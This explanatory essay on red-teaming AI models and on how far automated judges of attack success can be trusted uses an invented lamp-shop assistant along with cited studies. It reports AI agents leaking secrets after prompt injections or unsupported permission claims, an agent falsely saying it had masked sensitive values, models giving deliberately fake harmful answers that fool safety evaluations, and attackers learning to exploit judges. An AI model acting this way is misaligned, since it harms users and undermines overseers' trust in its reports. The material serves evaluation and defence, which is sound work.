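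1. The program restores the application to a known starting state, with known secrets in known places.
2. It records that state after the attacker has planted any material, so that it doesn't mistake the attacker's changes for the agent's.
3. The agent carries out its task.
4. The program searches the new records for the specific violation, such as real customer data in an outgoing email.
5. It records crashes and other execution errors separately, because an attack that never reached the agent doesn't show that the agent resisted it.

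In one scenario, which closely resembles the lamp shop, an agent that works for a merchant reads invoices and notes. The attack succeeds if a payment is newly marked as refunded during a task that didn't authorise refunds, even if the agent never mentions it. Writing "I have refunded the customer" without issuing the refund doesn't count.

In a trial with the red-teaming tool Promptfoo, the attacker spent ten messages trying to get a coding agent to reveal a secret key. The agent refused to show the key but agreed to run a test and report the error code. A judge that only tests for refusal might have counted that exchange as a success. The trial's check instead searched the ten replies for the protected values, found none, and counted the attack as a failure. But the agent had also posted the key's length and part of a fingerprint computed from the key. Whether that is a leak depends on the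 company's policy, and a search for the complete key won't detect it.

Another trial shows why the check should cover the whole conversation. An assistant at first refused to pass on a confidential memo, then accepted the attacker's unsupported claim to have permission. It obtained three protected facts from a second agent and posted them in a group chat. Message records and a saved file confirmed the leak. These are only two case studies, so they don't show how often agents' words and actions disagree.

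Checking the system's state doesn't fully replace reading the text. A promise of a refund doesn't change the payment records, but the lamp shop may have to honour it. If the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, it should treat promising a refund and paying one as separate goals, each with its own check. It should also log attempted actions, because it would want to know if an agent tried to send a private file, even if the attempt failed because the mail server was down.

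### Judging images

A user can ask an image generator for something harmless and get a harmful picture. A prompt specifies only a small part of an image, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. If a user asks for a picture of a criminal without mentioning race, for example, the model may supply a racial stereotype. Two objects that are innocent separately can also look offensive together. Adversarial Nibbler, a public red-teaming challenge, collected prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe images.

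In these cases the judge has to see the image, because the problem won't show up in the prompt alone or in whether the model refused or complied. The judge usually needs the prompt too, since a picture of police arresting a Black man may suit a request about civil-rights protests but reproduce a stereotype in response to "a criminal". Some failures appear only across many images. If a hundred requests for a doctor all produce men, the images show a bias that a judge couldn't find by looking at each one separately.

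StrongREJECT's ratings don't transfer easily to images either, since a picture can be degrading without being specific or convincing. Souly and colleagues designed the rubric for language models and say it is unclear whether it would suit models that handle images.

Raters often disagree about images because they usually have to infer what a picture means, and a symbol that is obviously hateful to one person may be meaningless to another. This may partly explain the disagreements between ethnic groups in DIVE, the dataset introduced in *Whose View of Safety?* A tester can ask raters to point to the part of the picture they object to and say why, which helps to show whether they disagree because someone missed a symbol or because their standards differ.

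## How far automated judges can be trusted

The judge applies the tester's chosen criterion to hundreds or thousands of replies and will get some of them wrong. A tester who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the real failure rate from the reported one, but these error rates can change with the attack, the target and the topic.

### Correcting the success rate

As in the first lamp-shop table, the ASR combines the real failures that the judge catches with the harmless replies that it wrongly flags. With *a* for the base rate:

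Expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*. If no attack ever works, the expected ASR is therefore the FPR, not zero. Solving for *a* gives the correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in the same form:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening, where imperfect tests create the same problem. If the shop's judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and the measured ASR is 6.7%, then the true rate is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05), or 2%, and more than two thirds of the measured successes are false alarms.

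With the same judge, other true rates would give these results:

| True failure rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 73.0% |

The judge overstates failure rates below one third and understates those above it. At one third, its false positives and false negatives cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the formula for this point, FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

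### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The shop has to estimate the TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, and a small set of labels gives rough estimates. Lee and colleagues include this in the uncertainty of the corrected rate:

Variance of *a* ≈ [ASR(1 − ASR) ÷ *n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ *h* + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ *f*] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

Here *n* is the number of attempts the judge has labelled, *h* is the number of harmless replies people have labelled to measure the FPR, and *f* is the number of real failures they have labelled to measure the TPR. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

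Suppose the shop's 6.7% comes from 1,000 attempts and it can afford 200 human labels. The table shows three ways to use those labels and omits the published method's small-sample adjustments.

| Use of the 200 human labels | Margin around the 2% estimate |
|---|---|
| Check the judge on 100 real failures and 100 harmless replies | ±5.3 points |
| Check the judge on 18 real failures and 182 harmless replies | ±4.1 points |
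| Label a random sample of the attempts and ignore the judge | ±1.9 points |

With an even split, the interval runs from zero to about 7%, so the shop has learned little about how often its assistant fails. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the FPR. When failures are rare, the researchers' allocation rule therefore puts most of the labels on harmless replies, about ten for every real failure here. That split is hard to arrange, because at a true failure rate of 2%, a person would have to read about 900 random replies to find 18 real failures.

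For this purpose, the shop would do better to ignore the judge and have people label a random sample. The margin is approximate, since 200 attempts would contain about four real failures, but the advantage is large. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge is most useful when the true rate is near 50% and the judge is very accurate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two replies is better, and none was accurate enough to beat using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

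The formula also treats attempts as independent, but a red-team log often contains many attempts at the same goal. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. It also redraws the judge's error rates each time. A tester could resample whole goals in the same way.

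### When the correction fails

If the reported ASR is lower than the estimated FPR, the corrected rate is negative. An ASR of 4% would give the shop a corrected rate of about −1.2%. Testers usually replace such a result with zero, but there may still have been failures. No correction can recover them when the judge flags none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with deployed transaction agents in which the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

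The same study shows how easily a tester can put the wrong error rate into the formula. Its judge caught about 20% of the defect *patterns*, but the formula needed the share of defective *turns* caught. The researchers therefore treat their corrected rates as rough illustrations. Similarly, a tester who reports success by goal needs error rates measured by goal.

A more common mistake is to use error rates measured on other data. Lee and colleagues allow the share of real failures to differ between the test and the labelled set, but they assume that the judge's error rates on real failures and on harmless replies are the same in both. Suppose the shop measured the judge's FPR as 5% on an old assistant, and the new one apologises so warmly that the FPR rises to 8%. If the new assistant really fails in 2% of attempts, the ASR will be about 9.6% and the corrected rate about 5.5%, nearly three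 times the true rate.

Such errors shift the corrected rate more when the TPR is close to the FPR, because the formula divides by their difference. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a one-point error in the ASR moves the corrected rate by ten points. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero.

Correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for two models can reverse their ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large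 enough gap between the models on this measure, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by this difference. In its simplest form, the tester labels a random sample of the attempts and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the failure rate in that sample. If the judge flagged 7% of the sample and people flagged 2%, the shop would subtract five percentage points from its ASR of 6.7% and get 1.7%. Fiedler found a refined version of this method more stable when the judge is weak. The method needs new labels for every target, but a tester would need some anyway to check whether the old error rates still hold.

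### "A coin flip for safety"

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) claims that red-teaming often makes judges almost useless, and it describes three possible causes. Attacks can distort the target's replies, different targets write in different styles, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as open violence. A judge that did well on ordinary replies from one model may therefore do badly on a red-team log.

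To test this, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, from simply asking to Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the text. A version of StrongREJECT picked out the replies that looked like successes, and people rated those from 1 to 5 for how fully the target had complied. The researchers then compared the human ratings with the verdicts of four other judges.

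On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% for those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cutoff for calling a reply harmful wouldn't have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B above a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

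The researchers report the size of the dataset as both 6,642 and 6,442 replies. The first is probably right, because they labelled 2,370 themselves and paid others to label 4,272. They also swap two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%.

The bigger problem is that people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The researchers did this because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. But this selection removed most of the easy cases and kept the harmless replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to difficult replies and is weak evidence of how accurate the judges would be on all replies.

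An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a log has 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful.

1. A first judge catches 90 of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 320 harmless ones, so about 22% of its flags are right.
2. A second judge also catches 90% of the harmful replies. It wrongly flags 400 harmless ones, including 256 of the 320 that fooled the first judge.
3. The tester keeps only what the first judge flagged and draws equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The second judge is right about 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 55%.

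Across all 10,000 replies, the second judge's accuracy is about 96%. The judges in the study may have been much worse, but its results can't show whether they were.

The study is more informative about flagged replies, which are the ones counted in an ASR. Human labels confirmed only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags as real successes, even though StrongREJECT had matched human ratings closely in earlier tests. Those tests used a different mix of replies, and Best-of-N gives a judge thousands of chances to flag a reply wrongly. The 22% figure therefore probably wouldn't apply to a test with one attempt per request.

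The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest, which is good evidence that false alarms can change which attack looks strongest. But multiplying by precision only removes false alarms, and doesn't add back the failures that the judge missed. In the lamp shop example, it would turn 6.7% into 1.8% instead of the true 2%. Because precision changes with the base rate, a tester also can't measure it on one attack and apply it to another.

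The researchers also offer a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handled most accurately. Average accuracy on these was 70%, up from 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). The 70% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the requests using the same verdicts they then used to measure accuracy. A shop that worries about refunds also still has to include them in its tests, even though promises are hard to judge.

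### Why other studies find high agreement

Other researchers have found close agreement between judges and people. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built an attacker for agents that use tools such as email and banking. They labelled 100 randomly chosen runs by GPT-5-mini agents, and their GPT-4.1 judge agreed with them on 94. With a sample of 100, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 88% to 97%. The study doesn't report whether the six disagreements were false alarms or missed failures, so readers can't use the 94% to work out the TPR and FPR that a correction needs.

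*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injections that reach an agent when it asks its user for clarification. Two models and three people labeled 200 runs. On whether the agent had fully carried out the attack, the two models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, and a model agreed with the people's consensus at 0.91. The people agreed with one another at 0.78 on a related statistic.

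The model agreed with the people's consensus more than the people agreed with each other. This is less surprising given that a consensus removes some individual mistakes, and the figure for people may also cover all five labels instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Agreement between the model and people was much lower (a kappa of 0.54) on whether the agent had completed the user's original task. The study's main success rates don't depend on these judges, because fixed programs checked whether each attack had achieved its goal.

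These results are compatible with those of *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The most important difference is probably the choice of cases. The *SIRAJ* sample was random, and the *ASPI* sample covered every attack condition, so both could include obvious failures and refusals. Neither sample was limited to cases that another judge had flagged.

The agent runs also contained clearer evidence. An agent that emails a password leaves a record of the tool call, and the *ASPI* judges saw the attacker's goal and the whole run. Their instructions were to count an attack as successful only if there was concrete evidence. People judging propaganda have only the text and may reasonably disagree about what it promotes. The *ASPI* judges were also newer general-purpose models, while the other study tested older specialised classifiers. Nobody has compared both groups of judges on both kinds of data, so it is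 unclear how much each difference matters.

### Using several judges

A tester can also take a majority vote of several judges. If three judges each have an FPR of 5% and make mistakes independently, at least two will wrongly flag the same reply 0.7% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote still has an FPR of 5%.

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared many of their mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. A separate test checked each judge on the replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right as little as 17% of the time on these replies. Mistakes in the human labels may explain part of the drop, since a wrong label causes every judge that read the reply correctly to be marked wrong.

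*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats judge reliability as something to measure in every test. A trained attacker held 15 conversations with three frontier models, and the same three models scored all 112 replies from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Two judges gave the same score 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the pair.

The three judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect the attack success rate (ASR). An attack counted as a success only if its median score was at least 4. Four attacks met this standard, and all three judges scored each of them 4 or 5. The researchers take this as a sign of high precision for clear successes, but the evidence is weak because there were only four cases and no human labels to check the judges against.

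Each model also judged its own replies. These scores averaged slightly higher than the other two models' scores for the same replies (1.87 against 1.76), but the sample is too small to show a bias. A tester can avoid this possible bias by using judges from a different model family than the target.

*ADVERSA* also shows that accurate judging can't make up for a failing attacker. In early 30-turn runs, the attacker gradually gave up its goal and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. A judge would correctly mark those exchanges as harmless, and the target would look safer than it was. Correcting for the judge's errors wouldn't help, because the problem is the attacker's poor adherence to its goal.

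### How repeated attempts collect false alarms

An attacker that keeps trying until the judge reports a success will eventually get one, even if the target never fails. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − FPR)^*k*, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate.

| Attempts per goal | FPR of 5% | FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
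| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 150 | over 99% | 78% |

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and the attacker makes 50 attempts per goal, attacks on a perfectly safe target would appear to succeed for about 92% of goals. A majority vote of three such judges, with independent errors, would still produce a false alarm for about 30% of goals. At Best-of-N's limit of 10,000 attempts, even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce a false alarm for 63% of goals.

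Real errors are not fully independent. At the other extreme, the judge might mislabel every reply for 5% of the goals and none for the rest. The share of goals with a reported success against the safe target would then stay at 5%, however many attempts the attacker made. Real tests fall between these extremes, and a tester can estimate where by running the judge on many known refusals for each goal.

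Correcting the final rate doesn't work well after such a search. With independent errors and 50 attempts, the per-goal false positive rate is 92%, so the per-goal true positive rate can be at most eight points higher. The correction divides by the difference between the two, which is 0.08 or less, so small errors in the measured rates would cause large errors in the corrected rate.

It is better to have a person check each reply the judge flags as a success during the search, so that the attacker can continue after a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being right, five flags give a 71% chance that at least one is. This helps only if the target sometimes fails, because every flag on a target that never fails is a false alarm.

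### Attacks that learn from the judge

Best-of-N finds the judge's mistakes by chance, but an attacker that learns from the verdicts can learn to trigger them, because a reply wrongly flagged as a failure earns the same reward as a real one. Attackers trained with reinforcement learning have already done this. One asked for vague security scripts because the detector counted any code as malware. If the lamp-shop judge flags every reply containing "of course", an attacker may learn to ask questions that get an enthusiastic but harmless answer.

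As the search continues, the attacker makes more of the attempts that the judge wrongly labels as successes, so the judge's false positive rate rises. A false positive rate measured on ordinary replies before the search will therefore be too low, and a success rate corrected with it will be too high.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one attack that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts. The researchers tracked several attacks over time, and human raters found later replies no more harmful than earlier ones. This is consistent with some attacks learning to exploit the judge, but doesn't prove it. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so some attacks may have stopped improving. The raters also saw only flagged replies, so an attack could have produced more real failures over time while the share of real failures among its flagged replies stayed the same.

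A tester can check for this problem by keeping one judge out of the search and using it only on the final results. If the success rate rises under the judge used in the search but not under the held-out judge, the attacker has probably learned the first judge's weaknesses. If both rates rise, the two judges may still share a weakness, so people should also read some of the late successes.

### Targets that give false answers

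The target's replies can also mislead the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites experiments by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which adding an apology to the start of a reply changed judges' preferences by up to 98%. It also cites *Strategic dishonesty can undermine AI safety evaluations of frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which found that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is deliberately false. Safety classifiers wrongly label these answers as real compliance.

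If the tester wants to know whether the target gives dangerous help, each of these answers is a false alarm. A target that often answers this way can have a higher ASR than one that refuses, although neither gives the attacker anything useful. Correcting the ASR with the judge's error rates on a model that refuses openly would not remove this difference, because that model's harmless replies look nothing like these.

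Human labels may not reveal the problem either. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the target seemed willing to comply, and were told to count harmful answers even if the details were wrong. A convincing fake would therefore count as a real success, and a judge that rejected it as fake would appear to be wrong. To measure how often this happens, a tester needs specialists to check whether the answers would work, at least for a random sample of the flagged replies.

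## When steering lowers the quality of labels

Directing an attacker towards neglected risks can make its findings less reliable, even if the judge stays the same. The argument for this trade-off has four steps:

1. An attacker that is free to choose makes most of its attempts where the target often fails. Steering moves attempts to cells where the target rarely fails.
2. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of its flags is right when real failures are rarer.
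3. The judge is no more accurate in the rare cells than elsewhere.
4. A flag on a steered attempt is therefore less likely to be right than a flag from a free search.

The claim about rarer failures and precision follows from arithmetic, but the claims about where steering leads the attacker and how well the judge performs there are sometimes false.

### A worked example

Suppose the lamp shop uses the same judge as before, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. In a free search, the assistant really fails in 20% of attempts. The shop then steers 100 attempts into a cell about warranties, where the assistant really fails in 2%. The numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such cells.

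| | Free search | Steered cell |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Real failures | 20 | 2 |
| Real failures that the judge flags | 18 | 1.8 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 4 | 4.9 |
| Precision | 82% | 27% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are far fewer real failures among the flagged attempts. A flag multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeded by TPR ÷ FPR, which is 18 for this judge. In the free search, a flag raises the odds of success from 1 to 4 to 4.5 to 1. In the steered cell, it raises them only from 1 to 49 to 18 to 49.

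Real detectors show the same effect. *StepShield* (2026) tested a model that looks for rogue behaviour in the records of coding agents. It caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, rates similar to those of the lamp-shop judge. Because 8.1% of the runs were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were right. If only 2% had been rogue, about 26% would have been right.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at 11 evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. They calculated that one of their own detectors would have a precision of 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 80% on a test set split evenly between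 attacks and other sessions.

### What it costs to check every flag

If the shop steers 100 attempts into each of 100 such cells, the judge will flag about 670 replies, of which 180 are real failures and 490 are false alarms. It will also miss about 20 real failures.

Weidinger and colleagues' annotators spent nearly 12 minutes on each conversation, usually split between two people. At that pace, reviewing 670 flags would take about 130 hours, including 95 hours on false alarms. Short lamp-shop replies would take less time, and replies that need a specialist would probably take more.

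Each confirmed failure takes about 43 minutes of review in the steered cells and 14 in the free search. But the free search would produce about 2,200 flags from the same 10,000 attempts, so checking all of them would take more than three times as long. Many of its 1,800 real failures might also be the same refund problem in different words. The steered search may therefore still be a better use of the shop's time.

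A second judge can reduce the work of checking flagged replies. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team run that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful request. It models a pattern-matching judge with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. If 5% of attempts really succeed, only about 14% of the judge's flags are correct. Sending the flagged replies to a second judge, with a true-positive rate of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, raises this precision to 57%. Both precision figures are calculated rather than measured in a red-team run.

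In the lamp shop's 100 cells, that second judge would cut the flags from 670 to about 200 and raise precision from 27% to 76%, but it would discard another 27 real failures. Both calculations assume that the two judges make independent mistakes.

### When an attempt drifts from its goal

Steering assigns every attempt to a category, and that label is wrong if the attacker pursues something else. Suppose 10 of the 100 warranty attempts drift into asking for refunds, where the assistant fails 20% of the time. The warranty cell then contains about 3.8 real failures, but only 1.8 of them concern warranties. With the same judge, about 20% of the flags are real warranty failures, down from 27% without the drift. Even a judge that identified improper promises perfectly would leave more than half of the cell's failures in the wrong category, because it doesn't check what each promise was about.

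An even spread of assigned goals can hide poor labels. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, had a Llama model write 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work. In 5,536 of them, the agent acts for an attacker because of an instruction planted in something it reads. Each of the six kinds of goal was assigned to between 850 and 1,005 of these attacks. But attacks with different assigned goals often behaved alike, and the researchers warn against using the goal labels to train or test classifiers.

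In the banking records, the model kept writing attacks in which the simulated banking agent forwarded or sent emails, even though the agent had no tool for sending messages. For one type of attack, a program rejected 2,160 records and accepted 256. About 91% of the rejections were for using an email tool. The program could catch these because it had a list of permitted tools, but it had no comparable way to check whether an attack had pursued its assigned goal.

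Some measures of diversity reward drift. *AutoRed* (2025) counts how far a prompt's meaning is from that of its starting prompt as diversity, so a prompt that abandons the original goal can score higher than one that keeps it. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) instead replaces prompts that drift from the chosen domain. It also uses patterns from successful prompts to replace those that keep failing, which may improve the success rate but could pull attempts back towards the target model's easy failures.

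A tester can limit the damage by recording separately whether the target failed at all and whether it failed in the assigned way. In STAR, the red teamers reported both. Recording both would let the lamp shop keep an accidental refund promise as a finding without counting it as a warranty failure.

### How many attempts a cell needs

Dividing a fixed number of attempts among more cells leaves fewer in each. Suppose people label all 100 attempts in the warranty cell correctly and find two failures. The 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%. If the shop pools all 100 cells and finds 200 failures in 10,000 attempts, the interval narrows to 1.7% to 2.3%, but that interval describes only the average over the cells.

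The judge's errors make the result for a single cell even harder to interpret. If the judge flags 6.7% of the 100 replies, correcting for its error rates gives an estimate of 2%, plus or minus about 5.8 percentage points, even if the shop knows those error rates exactly. A cell with no real failures would get seven or more flags about 23% of the time.

Ranking the cells by their number of flags can therefore be misleading. If all 100 cells had the same true failure rate of 2%, chance alone would typically give the worst-looking cell about 13 flags and the best-looking cell one or two. The shop might spend a week repairing the worst-looking cell and then see its count fall the next time, even if the repair did nothing.

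The shop would need about 1,140 correctly labelled attempts per cell to have an 80% chance of telling a cell with a 2% failure rate from one with 4%. For 100 cells, that is 114,000 attempts. An attacking model could write that many, but people would struggle to label them all. A shop with a smaller budget can use fewer, broader cells, or keep the small cells but use them only to find individual failures.

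### Steering doesn't always lead to rare failures

Some cells that attackers have never tried have high failure rates. In the 2022 Anthropic study, no crowdworker asked for harmful code, so there was no data on how often the model would have provided it. Steering into such a cell might raise the base rate, which would also raise precision.

The base rate also depends on the attacker. OpenAI's 2024 goal-trained attackers rarely achieved their assigned unsafe-content goals, but a stronger attacker might have achieved them more often against the same target. If a better attacker raised the real success rate in the warranty cell from 2% to 10%, the lamp-shop judge's precision would rise from 27% to 67%. At a real success rate of about 5%, half of the judge's flags would be correct.

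Training can produce such an attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, training brought a modest gain on new goals. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker, GPT-Red, that achieved most of its goals in unfamiliar scenarios. These gains improve precision only if the attacker has learned to make the target fail rather than to trigger false alarms from the judge.

When a capable attacker still rarely succeeds in a cell, the target is probably robust there, at least against that attacker. If the judge keeps its usual error rates, most flags in that cell will be wrong, and the trade-off is hardest to avoid here.

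### The judge can do worse in a steered cell

Steering often leads to unusual cases, which a judge may label less accurately than the cases used to test it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that evaluations may overlook subtle risks in categories that are hard for judges.

The kind of harmless material in a cell also affects the number of false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues included "hard negatives", legitimate sessions that look like attacks. With the attack rate held at 2%, changing the share of hard negatives moved their detector's precision from 3.9% to 11.7%. Similarly, a lamp-shop cell full of correctly explained refund rules would produce more false alarms than one about light bulbs.

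In *AgentDrift*, the Llama model that wrote the records also reviewed them. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because they contained "suspicious content", although structural checks and a manual audit supported the original labels. The model accepted about 90% of the ordinary benign records, so a test on those alone would have made it look much more reliable. Its task was to check the quality of whole records, so its rejection rate is not exactly an FPR for attack success.

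The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained also did worse with unfamiliar tools. When fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools from the training data, the ranking of some detectors reversed. None of the detectors trained on *AgentDrift* could tell hijacked from ordinary sessions better than chance on AgentDojo, another benchmark. A general-purpose model trained on neither did much better, scoring a hijacked session above an ordinary one 93% of the time. But under its released decision rule, its precision at a 2% attack rate was only 9.6%.

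*Agentic Security* reports that PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool, can record an attempt as unsuccessful when the scorer could not evaluate the reply, for example because the provider blocked it. According to the paper, this probably hides successful attacks more often than failed ones, though it doesn't measure the effect. If so, cells about the most severe harms would look safer than they are. Testers should report these attempts separately as unscored.

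### When a specific goal improves the labels

Steering also narrows the question the judge has to answer, so the tester can write a more precise rubric. A judge for the warranty cell only has to decide whether the assistant promised a repair that the warranty excludes, whereas a general safety judge has to consider every way a reply could be harmful.

In a rare cell, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching more failures does. If the lamp-shop judge caught every real warranty failure, its precision would rise only from 27% to 29%. The rows below show the larger effect of lowering the FPR, assuming a TPR of 0.9.

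| FPR | Precision at 20% real success | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 49% | 27% |
| 2% | 92% | 70% | 48% |
| 0.2% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

To keep the free search's precision of 82% in the warranty cell, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.4%, roughly a twelfth of its original rate. A slightly better rubric is unlikely to achieve that.

This also limits what matched annotators can do. STAR claims to improve both steerability and signal quality, and its in-group annotators flagged more hate speech than other annotators did. Even if they caught more real failures without raising more false alarms, the precision of flags in a rare cell would hardly change. They would improve precision more by recognising harmless references that outsiders mistake for abuse. STAR did not measure whether they do this.

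Some evidence suggests that explicit rules can make labels much more accurate. An early version of the *AgentDrift* instructions described the labels loosely, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that fewer than one in ten labels on attacked records were correct. After they rewrote the instructions around explicit rules, a manual audit of 1,200 finished records found label correctness of 99.6%. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the model was labelling events it had written itself, whereas a judge has to work out what an unfamiliar target did.

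Programmatic checks can lower the FPR further when a failure leaves a clear trace. In one case from *OpenART* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 wrote a public report and said it had masked the sensitive values. A program found protected markers still in the file, and a model judge confirmed that the agent had moved protected material into the published report. Because the goal was specific, the tester had control over the attempt and good evidence for the label.

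Even judges that work from such evidence can raise too many false alarms for a cell where attacks rarely succeed. In *SynChain* (2026), people who hadn't seen the model judge's verdicts audited 100 runs by computer-using agents. The judge agreed with them on 96, and all four mistakes were false alarms. The reported kappa of 0.911 implies that people confirmed about 32 or 64 successes, which gives an FPR of roughly 6% or 11%. In a cell with 2% real success, only about 15% to 26% of such a judge's flags would be correct. This estimate is rough because it depends on only four mistakes.

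A program can also apply its rule exactly and still measure the wrong thing. The NVIDIA team's detector looked for image links designed to carry private data out of a conversation. It counted replies even when the link held only a placeholder for a home address and no address had leaked. The detector had recognised the link correctly, but the tester would still have to decide whether writing such a link counts as a failure. Programs are even less suited to goals such as subtle propaganda, where no particular string or action marks a failure.

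Steering is therefore most likely to improve labels when the assigned failure is narrowly defined and leaves evidence that is hard to produce by accident, as with an unauthorised refund in the payment records. A person should check a warranty answer that merely sounds too generous, because it meets neither condition.

### Errors in findings and errors in rates

Low precision matters most when someone acts on a single flag. If the lamp shop rewrites its warranty instructions because of one false alarm, the change is a mistake even if the estimate of the overall failure rate is correct. Someone has to read the flagged reply before the shop changes anything.

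A failure rate can be accurate even if nobody knows which flags are correct. Across the 100 cells, the corrected rate is 2%, with a margin of about 0.6 points if the shop knows the judge's error rates in those cells and the attempts are independent. The shop would then know that roughly 200 attempts succeeded, but not which of the 670 flags were correct.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how closely testers steer an attacker and measures the accuracy of the resulting labels. Weidinger and colleagues leave controlled tests of STAR's innovations to future work. For now, the argument that steering trades off against label quality relies on arithmetic and on indirect evidence about how attackers and judges behave.

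A direct test could run a free search and a steered search with the same attacker and target, and apply both a general judge and a goal-specific judge to every reply. People who don't know which search produced a reply would then label random samples of the flagged and unflagged replies. If the goal-specific judge's flags were as precise in the steered search as the general judge's flags in the free search, better labels would have made up for the rarer failures.

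## What success and failure rates can establish

Suppose the lamp shop has dealt with steering and judging, so that every attempt pursues its assigned goal and every label is right. The results are still much better evidence about the failures that happened than about failures that nobody found.

### One confirmed failure

A single improper refund promise disproves the claim that the assistant never makes one, however many correct replies the log contains. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of result an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism of attack success rates.

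A failure proves only that the model can fail under the conditions in which it happened. If the attacker could rewrite the returns policy, the promise proves nothing about ordinary customers, who can't. A failure still counts if it doesn't happen every time, because models choose their words partly at random. If a message gets the promise only once in 50 tries and thousands of customers send it, some of them will get the promise.

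*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that produced such proofs for 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, participants could plant text in one place that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. They had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide it from its user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants broke every model, and a few wrong labels would hardly weaken that result.

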